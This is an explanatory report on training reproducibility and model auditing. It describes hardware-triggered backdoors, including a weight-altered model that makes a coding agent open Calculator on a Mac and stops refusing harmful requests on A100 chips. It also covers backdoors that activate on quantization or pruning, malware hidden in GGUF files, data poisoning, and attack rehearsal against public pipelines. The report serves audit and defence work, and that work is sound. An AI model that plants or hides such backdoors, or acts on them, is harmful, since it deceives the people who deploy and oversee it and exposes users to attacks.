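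Long and Paulo call their report a preliminary research note and say they do not know why the method works. Each result is an average over five seeds, so one lucky run does not explain it. But the experiment involved a harmless preference in a small model trained with LoRA, and nobody has shown that a mask could make a large model dangerous in this way.

It does show how little an auditor might learn from the data alone. A random number generator chose the numbers, so they contain no message about elephants. The bias comes entirely from the mask. If every reply contained ten numbers, the mask would be about 200,000 yes-or-no choices. Picking the best of a trillion seeds gives a developer only about as much control as 40 such choices.

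### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should pay most attention to the parts of a recipe that give the developer many separate choices. These include lists of removed documents, masks, weights that make some examples count more than others, and any data order that is not a simple shuffle. For each one, the developer should publish the program that produced it and explain its purpose. The reviewer can then run the program and check that its output matches. A file of 50,000 masked positions published without such a program should fail the review.

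A reviewer has to read the program as well as run it, because the program may be the source of the bias. Long and Paulo's mask comes from a fairly simple calculation that a developer could describe as a "quality score". The reviewer would have to notice that the calculation uses 50 questions about favourite animals. If a model computes the scores, the reviewer also needs that model and a record of its training.

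Comparison runs can show whether a choice has side effects. The reviewer could replace the developer's mask with a random one that covers the same share of tokens, train again and compare the two models. In the elephant experiment, this would reveal a large difference that no reasonable explanation of the mask would predict. Developers use filters and masks to change the model, so a difference alone is not evidence of wrongdoing. The reviewer has to judge whether the stated purpose accounts for the change. The reviewer could also easily miss a difference in behaviour that nobody thought to test.

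Some harmful choices have good explanations. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, a backdoor appeared with batches of 256 examples but not with batches of 64 or fewer. Developers often choose large batches because they use hardware more efficiently, so asking for the reason behind the batch size would not have exposed the problem.

### Rerunning with other seeds

To learn how much the original seed mattered, a reviewer can keep everything else the same and train again with several new seeds.

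If a behaviour appears in every run, its cause is probably in the corpus, the code or the settings. If it appears only in the released model, the developer may have searched for a seed that produces it, or it may have arisen by chance. Runs can differ greatly without any manipulation, as Hu and colleagues' runs with identical settings did.

Suppose the reviewer trains 19 new models and the released model is more dishonest than all of them. If its seed was chosen fairly, this would happen about one time in 20. Such a result would justify a closer look, but a reviewer who compared 100 behaviours would expect about five of them by chance.

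New seeds would not expose the backdoor in the bank's loan model. A model from a rerun with honest random draws would almost certainly lack the company's key, but no efficient test could distinguish it from the original. The bank's best option would be to replace the original with the new model. For a biased mask, changing the seed might weaken the effect without removing it, so the reviewer should also vary the mask.

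These reruns do not have to match the original bit for bit, so the reviewer can use ordinary training software, which runs much faster than software that uses exact arithmetic. Repeating a large pretraining run 19 times would still be too expensive for almost any reviewer, but repeating a short fine-tuning run like the elephant experiment is much more realistic.

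## Identical weights that behave differently on different machines

Seeds, masks and data order all affect the weights that training produces. A model's answers also depend on the machine that runs those weights. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by squaring 10,000 copies of 0.01 and adding the results. The sum should be exactly 1, but an NVIDIA A100 chip returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905, because the two chips group the additions differently.

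Möller and colleagues therefore write a model's output as f_θ(x; h), where θ is the weights, x the input and h the hardware. The training equation does not contain h, so two people with the same verified file can still run slightly different functions.

In an honest model, these differences matter mainly when two possible answers are almost tied, but they can add up over a long answer. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Yuan and colleagues in which accuracy on a maths competition varied by up to 9% across 12 hardware and software set-ups.

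### Making two chips disagree about a picture

Möller and colleagues used these differences to build a backdoor triggered by the chip. They altered image classifiers so that a chosen picture got the right label on one chip and a wrong label on another. A company that inspects models on small development machines and runs them on larger ones could miss the backdoor even if it tested the picture the attacker chose.

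The team first trained the classifier until two labels were nearly tied for the chosen picture. They then made many copies, each with tiny changes to the weights, and kept one that labeled the picture differently on the two chips.

They tested three common classifiers (ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a Vision Transformer) on an H100, an A100, an A40, a Quadro RTX 6000 and an A100 partitioned by virtualisation software. With 100 attempts for each pair, they report success rates above 94%, except for ResNet-18 on the two A100 set-ups, which gave identical bits and so left the attacker no difference to exploit. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. They could also make a single chip give the wrong label while all the others gave the right one, with success rates between 64% and 99%.

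The attack worked more than half the time with up to four chosen pictures, but was ineffective with larger sets.

Making one layer exact would not solve the problem. In the Vision Transformer, most of the difference between some chips arose in the first layer, while in the other two classifiers it built up across many layers. When the team changed only the Vision Transformer's first layer, the success rate fell just from 96% to 95%, even though some pairs of chips compute that layer identically. Changes to the first layer can work through differences that arise in later layers.

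The team also tried several defences. Adding slight random noise to the picture left the backdoor working, but stronger noise disabled it. Processing the picture in a batch with others had no effect in some set-ups and stopped the backdoor almost completely in others. The table shows how many backdoors survived two further defences.

| Defence | Vision Transformer | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
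|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model partly in 16-bit arithmetic | about 25% | about 10% | about 20% |
| One step of training on clean pictures | 6.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Three steps of training on clean pictures | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Möller and colleagues recommend the extra training, but it changes the weights, so the user's file no longer has the hash that auditors verified. A user who wants both protections has to record the extra steps so that somebody else can replay them.

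### Language models with a hardware trigger

Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *FloatDoor*, built a backdoor that works on any prompt. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models to amplify the small numerical differences between machines into a clear internal signal, then trained the later layers to act on it.

In a 4-billion-weight model, the signal controlled an invisible character at the start of each answer, and that character identified the machine. The model produced the right character 92% to 99% of the time, depending on which machines the team compared. The machines included several NVIDIA chips, Google's AI chips, and processors from Amazon and Alibaba.

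The team then made an 8-billion-weight model write insecure code on one type of chip. On a set of deliberately difficult programming tasks, 49.0% of the programs it wrote on an A100 had a vulnerability, compared with 15.7% on an H200. The rate before the final stage of training was 11.8%, so a tester with an H200 would have seen little cause for alarm. Scores on two standard tests changed by less than two points.

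Running the model with 32-bit numbers, or deleting the smallest tenth of its weights, cut the invisible character's success rate from 100% to below 1%. Loose and colleagues did not test these defences on the insecure code. Higher precision may fail against an attacker who expects it, because Möller and colleagues built working backdoors in classifiers that used 32-bit numbers.

### A greeting that opens Calculator

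CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was connected to an altered Qwen model. The researchers typed "hello Mr Andersen". When the model ran on a Mac, the agent opened the Calculator program. When it ran on an A100, the agent only replied politely. The weight files on the two machines had matching hashes, and the agent had permission to run commands in both cases.

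The cause was the treatment of subnormals, the numbers closest to zero. The model uses the 16-bit format bfloat16, whose smallest ordinary positive number is 2⁻¹²⁶. Subnormals extend the range down to 2⁻¹³³. Doubling 2⁻¹³⁰ should give 2⁻¹²⁹ without rounding, because the format can represent both numbers exactly. CertiK doubled 4,096 numbers of this size, some of them negative. The A100 doubled them all correctly, but the Mac returned zero every time.

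A number that small can matter because many units in a language model multiply a signal by a second value, called a gate. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) explains that a tiny gate value keeps the unit active on the A100 but becomes zero on the Mac, so the unit contributes nothing there. CertiK trained the model so that such units held back the command on the A100 but let it go ahead on the Mac.

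CertiK also altered a larger Qwen model so that it stopped refusing requests on the A100. Antipov (2026) reports the results in a Russian news article, *Apple и NVIDIA по-разному считают одни и те же числа*. The original model refused all 20 test requests on both machines. The altered model still refused all 20 on the Mac, but none of its answers on the A100 contained a standard refusal. On 18 further requests, 17 answers on the Mac contained signs of refusal and none on the A100 did. The automatic check looked only for typical refusal phrases, so these figures do not show how often the model gave harmful help.

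CertiK sells security services, so it benefits if companies worry about this problem, and its tests were small. But anyone with the two machines can repeat the doubling test, and Loose and colleagues had already found hardware triggers in language models using a different method.

If every machine ran the model with RepOps, which turns subnormals into zero on all devices, they would all behave like the Mac, and Calculator would probably open on each of them. The model would be no safer, but a tester could find the problem on any machine.

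### What replaying the training would reveal

Möller and colleagues altered existing models, as did CertiK. A hash check or a replay of the claimed training would detect those changes, as well as edits made with Lazarus.

A developer could also put the backdoor in the published recipe. Loose and colleagues trained their model on a single machine, using recordings of its internal activity on the other machines. If a developer published those recordings with the code, an auditor could reproduce the weights exactly, including the backdoor. A reviewer would have a fair chance of noticing the backdoor, because the code explicitly rewards the model for behaving differently on different hardware.

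Hardware-dependent faults can also arise by accident. Many users run a model through a compiler, which rearranges the model's calculations to run faster on a particular machine. The blog post *on trusting semantic level trust* summarises a study that searched 100 popular models for inputs that could trigger different behaviour after compilation, and found them in 31 models, although nobody had planted a backdoor.

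### The compressed files that people run

People who run models on their own computers usually download a *quantized* copy of the developer's weights, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four instead of 16. Someone other than the developer usually makes this copy. Even if the developer signed the original weights to prove where they came from, that signature does not cover the copy.

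*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, a common format for quantized models. Of these, 198 contained model weights. For 148 of the 198, outsiders could obtain the full-precision weights and any calibration data used in the conversion. But none of the 198 recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings that an exact rebuild may need, and the file format has no field for them. Only 19 model descriptions named the version of the conversion software.

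The missing details matter because the converter divides the weights into blocks and searches for the best scale for each block. When two scales are almost equally good, a rounding difference can change which one the converter selects, and therefore which numbers it stores.

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories whose publisher disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they matched one. They then supplied two missing details:

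- *The format of each part.* The label "Q4_K_M" suggests one 4-bit format, but publishers keep some parts of the model at higher precision, and the label does not identify which.
- *The rounding of a × b + c.* Some builds of the converter round once and others twice, as in the training arithmetic.

With both details, seven of the eight files matched on an ordinary PC processor and five on an Arm processor. The eighth file came from an older version of the converter, whose compiled code depends on the processor of the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, but none reproduced the file.

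A complete link to the signed original also requires an earlier step, in which the publisher converts the developer's files to a 16-bit GGUF file. Liu and Tsai reproduced this step exactly for one repository but could not reproduce that repository's 4-bit file. They report no repository for which both steps matched.

The calibration data also make the compressed model harder to reproduce. They record which weights matter most when the model processes sample text, and the converter uses them to choose scales. Liu and Tsai recomputed one set from the same text and got slightly different values for all 186 entries. Their version changed 141 of the 335 parts of the compressed model. The publisher therefore has to supply the exact calibration file, and a match does not show that the file is harmless.

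A checker could accept small differences instead, but an attacker could then hide changes among them. Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small, randomly placed edits to a 1.5-billion-weight model could pass as ordinary variation between machines. Fewer edits are enough if the attacker chooses them well. Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly changing only the weights for one word, and none of their statistical tests detected the change.

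With one compiler setting, which makes the converter round twice, both kinds of processor produced identical files for all four formats in the main test. The effect on model quality was too small to distinguish from zero. The setting was still not the default in September 2026.

Even a repeatable conversion can activate a backdoor. Liu and Tsai cite *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 study in which an attacker prepares the original weights to behave well until somebody quantizes them. The person who converts the file does nothing wrong, and every honest rebuild matches. Egashira, in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, applied the idea to *pruning*, which shrinks a model by removing its less important weights. The attacker puts the harmful behaviour in weights that pruning will probably keep and cancels it with weights that pruning will probably remove. After pruning, the models obeyed harmful requests up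 to 95.7% of the time. Testing the original would not reveal this, so testers need to examine the compressed file.

GGUF files contain more than weights, too. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned about 3.27 million repositories and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The main attacker hid a Windows program after the weights. A later change to the chat template, which formats each prompt, made the model print the command that would unpack the program. Liu and Tsai compared only the weights in their rebuilding trial, because the converter can write local file names into the rest of the file. Comparing only the weights would miss both tricks, so a checker should also compare the template and look for extra data.

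### Getting the same answer on every machine

*Reproducible inference* means getting the same output, bit for bit, from a finished model each time it receives the same input. It is easiest on a fixed set-up. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports identical results from ordinary software with a fixed chip model, software versions, number format and division of work among chips. Some models that store their weights as whole numbers still varied in their outputs.

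Other users' requests can also change the result, because a server processes several requests together and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that keep this order the same for any batch size. With these routines, a Qwen model gave identical output in 1,000 repeated runs, according to Hatta. The routines do not make results match across different types of chip.

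Cooper and colleagues address that problem with ReproFuse, which fixes the order of additions in the matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's work. With ReproFuse, all seven of their test calculations gave identical bits on an A100, an L40S and an H100, while none did with LayerCast, an earlier method that relies on 32-bit arithmetic. ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast. However, some parts of the model still run on ordinary software, and the tests covered only NVIDIA chips, so ReproFuse does not yet fix differences between NVIDIA and Apple chips.

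In their experiments, some differences had a simpler cause: the standard template for one Llama model inserts the current date into every prompt. When a test ran past midnight, two chips appeared to differ on up to 37.6% of prompts because they had received different text. Comparing machines therefore requires keeping the whole prompt identical, including the parts that software adds.

The software that trains a model and the software that runs it can also produce different results from the same weights. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a post-training run on a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model in which the two performed exactly the same arithmetic. The run used a single machine and took 2.4 times as long as the usual method.

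### Testing on the machine that will run the model

Until different machines produce the same outputs from the same weights, an agency that adopts a public model should test the exact file it will use on its own hardware and software. CertiK gives the same advice and, according to Antipov, also recommends retesting after any change of hardware, drivers or inference software. An agency that rents computing power should ask which chips its requests may run on, since a cloud provider may use several types.

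The agency could also run the same tests on a second type of machine. Exact outputs will often differ even if the model has no backdoor, so testers should compare rates of bad behaviour. The insecure-code backdoor had rates of 49.0% and 15.7%, a gap that about 40 comparable programming tasks on each machine would usually reveal. The comparison works only if one of the two machines is the attacker's target.

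Neither test would be likely to find a backdoor that affects one chosen picture unless the testers included that picture. CertiK also recommends controlling which commands agents may run. The demonstration opened Calculator only because Codex had permission to run a command on the Mac.

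## Tracing a bad behaviour back through a replayable run

Suppose a test or an incident reveals that a model runs an unfamiliar script whenever a certain company's name appears in a file path. The developer will want to know which training documents caused this. If the run is replayable, investigators can change one thing, train again and see whether the behaviour disappears. Such controlled experiments are the strongest argument for bitwise reproduction as a safety tool, but somebody must first suspect a fault, and reproduction cannot show that a model is harmless.

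### Changing one thing at a time

The released weights are W = T(D, C, s, E). The investigator compares them with

W₋ = T(D₋, C, s, E)

where D₋ is the corpus without the suspect documents. This is *counterfactual retraining*. The code, random choices and arithmetic stay the same, so any difference in behaviour must come from the change to the corpus.

With ordinary training software, the second run would also differ because of rounding. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, a paper on predicting the effects of removing training data, separate this noise from other errors. Let w describe which documents the corpus contains, f(w) how the resulting model behaves, and f̂(w) a prediction of that behaviour. The average squared error is

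E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²]

A better method can reduce the first term. The second term is the variation between runs on the same data, which no method can predict from the data. Fixing the seed and the arithmetic eliminates this variation, so the investigator can ask what the documents did to this particular model, not just what they do to similar models on average.

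Hall and colleagues make a similar argument for Levanter. A *loss spike*, a sudden jump in a large model's prediction error during training, may be caused by a bug, the data, the state of the optimizer or an unlucky random draw. Exact replay lets an engineer return to a point before the spike, make one change and run the same steps again. Otherwise, the spike might disappear by chance and the engineer would wrongly credit the change. Hall and colleagues do not describe a spike that they diagnosed this way.

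Donaghy and colleagues, who developed Open-1B, diagnosed a fault in an earlier run by replacing parts of the training setup one at a time. The gradients in the first part of the network had grown enormously after about 2,000 steps. Replacing the attention code, the order of additions, the data sampler or the learning rate did not fix the fault. It disappeared only when they replaced the 8-bit layers with 16-bit ones, which showed that rounding the weights to 8 bits was responsible.

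The investigator should replace each suspect document with a harmless one of exactly the same number of tokens, because deleting it would shift all the later text. Any replacement alters the weights slightly, and later training steps can amplify the change, so a second run should replace the same number of randomly chosen documents. If the backdoor appears after the random replacements but not after the suspect documents are replaced, the suspect documents probably caused it.

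Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ran this kind of experiment on grammar. They trained models with 67 million weights on Wikipedia and estimated which sentences had most helped them learn each of 15 grammatical patterns. They set aside direct examples of the pattern, removed the 60,000 most helpful of the remaining sentences, and retrained with the same starting weights and data order. Accuracy on the pattern typically fell 12 percentage points further than when they removed 60,000 similar sentences at random. Removing the sentences that supported a different pattern typically lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. An investigator who looks only for documents that openly show the bad behaviour could miss much of what caused it.

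### Narrowing the search with checkpoints

An investigator can use Open-1B's roughly 810 checkpoints to look for the start of a backdoor before retraining anything. If the investigator knows the trigger, and the backdoor only grows stronger during training, they can halve the run repeatedly, as in the search for a disputed step, but test the checkpoint at each midpoint for the backdoor instead of comparing hashes. About ten tests narrow the onset to 100 steps. In the main part of the run, those steps contain about 472 million tokens, or some 350,000 documents. If the investigator replays them and saves the state after every step, seven more tests identify the step at which the backdoor first passes the test's threshold. That step contains about 3,500 documents, which one person could skim in 58 hours at a minute each.

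The search works best when the poisoned documents appear close together. Open-1B's software finishes one file of a dataset before starting the next, so poison confined to a single file would be fairly concentrated. If an attacker spread 250 poisoned documents evenly through the run, one would appear about every 324 steps, and most stretches of 100 steps would contain none. The search would find when their combined effect became visible, but the documents there might all be clean.

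The backdoor may also weaken and return. Souly and colleagues found that clean training gradually weakened theirs, and some of Clarke and colleagues' models learned a backdoor and then lost it. Testing every tenth checkpoint first would show whether the backdoor's strength rises steadily, but would take about 80 more tests.

A backdoor in a base model may also stay hidden until post-training, as happened in some of Hu and colleagues' models, so an investigator might have to post-train every checkpoint before testing it.

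Once the investigator has a list of suspect documents, the most direct test is to retrain without them. The table gives approximate costs for Open-1B, based on the speeds that Donaghy and colleagues measured.

| Experiment | H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Replay 100 steps | 25 |
| Retrain the whole model exactly, with a hash at every step | 32,000 |
| Retrain the whole model exactly, without hashes | 25,000 |
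| Retrain the whole model in ordinary PyTorch | 4,700 |

An exact rerun can start from the last checkpoint before the first suspect document, so it takes much less compute if all the suspect documents appear late in training.

With the compute needed for one exact rerun with hashes, the investigator could train nearly seven models in PyTorch, some with the suspect documents and some without. Comparing these models would show whether the documents usually cause a backdoor, which is more useful to a developer planning a replacement model. The exact rerun shows whether the documents caused the backdoor in the released model. Exactness is probably most valuable in short experiments between checkpoints, which take little compute and may have effects small enough for rounding noise to hide.

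### Matching the model's words

Searching the corpus for distinctive text, such as a web address in the harmful command, takes less compute than any of these experiments. The Allen Institute automated this kind of search for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds long passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data, then shows the documents containing the most distinctive ones. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens, about ten times the size of Open-1B's corpus, in about 4.5 seconds per answer. In one story written by the model, the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits.

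Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the answer, because the model might have produced the same words without it. The tool also cannot find a cause that shares no words with the behaviour, such as the number lists that passed on a preference for owls. Dai and colleagues also removed sentences that shared vocabulary with their grammar tests, but this did less damage than removing the sentences chosen by estimated influence.

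### Estimating a document's influence

An *influence function* estimates how a model's behaviour would change if a training example counted for slightly more or less, without retraining the model. For a training example z and a test case q, the usual formula is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The two gradients describe how z and q would each change the weights. The score is high when learning from z would also improve the prediction of q. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradients change as the weights change, and its inverse corrects for this. For Open-1B, H would have about 2.6 billion billion entries, so practical methods must approximate it.

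In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether these methods find the right examples. They trained small models with and without sentences containing a particular fact or grammatical construction, then checked the ten training sentences that each method ranked highest. For constructions such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of those sentences contained the construction. For facts such as the capital of Poland, at most 35% mentioned both the country and the city. Plain word matching sometimes did better. It found sentences with words such as "himself" perfectly, while the best influence method reached 30%.

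The results for facts suggest that poison of the kind Hu and colleagues used may be hard to trace, because it states the link between trigger and command as if it were a fact. A link repeated in thousands of documents might be easier to find, but nobody seems to have tested this. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken attributions could lead to "unwarranted blame" or to the removal of the wrong data.

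Methods sometimes disagree because they measure different things. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, used an image classifier simple enough to calculate influence exactly. Removing an example and giving it more weight still ranked the training examples differently, as did different ways of measuring the classifier's behaviour. For a backdoor, the investigator should probably measure how much the trigger raises the probability of the harmful command. The usual measure, prediction error on the whole response, could favour documents that only taught the model to write terminal commands.

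### Following the gradients backwards

MAGIC replaces the approximate formula with an exact derivative through the whole training run. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the algorithm it relies on, REPLAY. REPLAY works backwards from the final weights, calculating how a small change at each step would affect the final behaviour. Storing every intermediate state would take too much space, so it saves a few and recomputes the rest. The recomputed states have to match the originals, so the method depends on deterministic training.

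Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by fine-tuning Google's Gemma-2B and then retraining it without random 1% samples of the data. MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual results, while two earlier methods did no better than guessing. But MAGIC needs a separate calculation for each test case, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. At that ratio, one test case for Open-1B would take roughly 100,000 to 160,000 H100-hours.

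MAGIC may not work over such a long run anyway. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a model with 86 million weights that learned arithmetic over 30,518 steps. The calculated effect grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards. Over the whole run, that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, far beyond the range of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and nearly 45% of the scores became unusable. Capping the growth made the scores usable, but they predicted the results of retraining little better than chance.

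Short windows worked much better. In a model with 152 million weights, scores for 100 steps at a time had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the results of retraining. Open-1B's checkpoints are also 100 steps apart, so an investigator could narrow the search to the stretch between two checkpoints, rank its documents with MAGIC, replace the highest-ranked ones and replay the stretch. Nobody appears to have tried this on Open-1B, which has about ten times as many weights. Its 8-bit arithmetic may cause trouble, because MAGIC needs small changes in the data to have smooth effects on the result.

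The rankings also applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the same pieces of text ranked in an almost unrelated order. Broad categories were more stable, and worked arithmetic examples had unusually strong effects in every run. A model trained without those examples solved none of 200 test problems, while one trained without the same amount of random text solved 148. Removing a whole suspicious source may therefore be a safer remedy than removing the individual documents with the highest scores.

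### Finding harmful training examples

Several studies have tried these methods on unsafe behaviour, mostly after fine-tuning. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful advice that made them misaligned more broadly. They scored each example's contribution to the misalignment, filtered the data by score and retrained. The misalignment became much stronger or weaker depending on which examples they kept. The scores worked best for the model that had produced them. A simple rating of how harmful each example looked also identified important ones, so finding visibly bad data may not require influence estimates.

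The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) includes a similar test, in which researchers removed the 30 examples that each method ranked as most unsafe and retrained the model. In one setting, removing the examples chosen by an influence method made the model safer than removing those chosen by a safety classifier. But the literature review in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed a language model's training data. An investigator who finds a high influence score should therefore run an experiment before concluding that the document did harm.

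### What an investigation needs

None of these methods can start until somebody notices the behaviour. A backdoor that inserts subtle bugs into code might go unnoticed for years.

The investigator also needs the trigger, or a good guess at it, because without it every checkpoint will look normal. After an incident, the first thing to preserve is therefore the exact input, including any files or web pages the agent read. If nobody saved it, the investigator has to recover the trigger from the model. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for this task, assumes that the auditor has only the weights, partly because an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data. A replayable release protects against such deletion, because rerunning the training without the poisoned documents will not reproduce the released weights bit for bit.

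Replays are also expensive. A university could afford to replay a few stretches of Open-1B, but few outsiders would spend 32,000 H100-hours on one experiment, and replaying the largest commercial models would cost far more. The developer is the most likely to have the chips, but it may not want to find an embarrassing cause.

### Rehearsing an attack

A public pipeline also helps attackers. Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can test poisoned text on the released filters. An attacker with published checkpoints can also rehearse the training by starting from a late checkpoint, training for a few hundred steps on data that includes the draft poisoned documents, and testing for the backdoor. The attacker can also run the searches an investigator would use and rewrite any document that stands out.

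REPLAY can also help design poisoned training data. Engstrom and colleagues used it to alter training images so that a classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had reduced it only to 91%. Attacks of this kind seem less effective on language models so far. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* reports that Infusion, which uses influence estimates to choose and alter training examples, changed behaviour reliably only in image models.

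Exact replay probably helps investigators more than attackers, because an investigator has to explain one finished run. An attacker wants poisoned data that will work in somebody else's future run, with an unknown seed and corpus, so approximate experiments are good enough. Souly and colleagues, for example, tested their German backdoor on Pythia's published checkpoints without needing a bitwise match.

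A developer can make rehearsal less useful by drawing a new seed after fixing the corpus. Lee and colleagues' rankings did not carry over to new seeds, so an attack tuned to one run would probably lose some precision in the next. A new seed would do little against cruder poison, such as the 250 gibberish documents, whose effect did not depend on the order in which the model read them.
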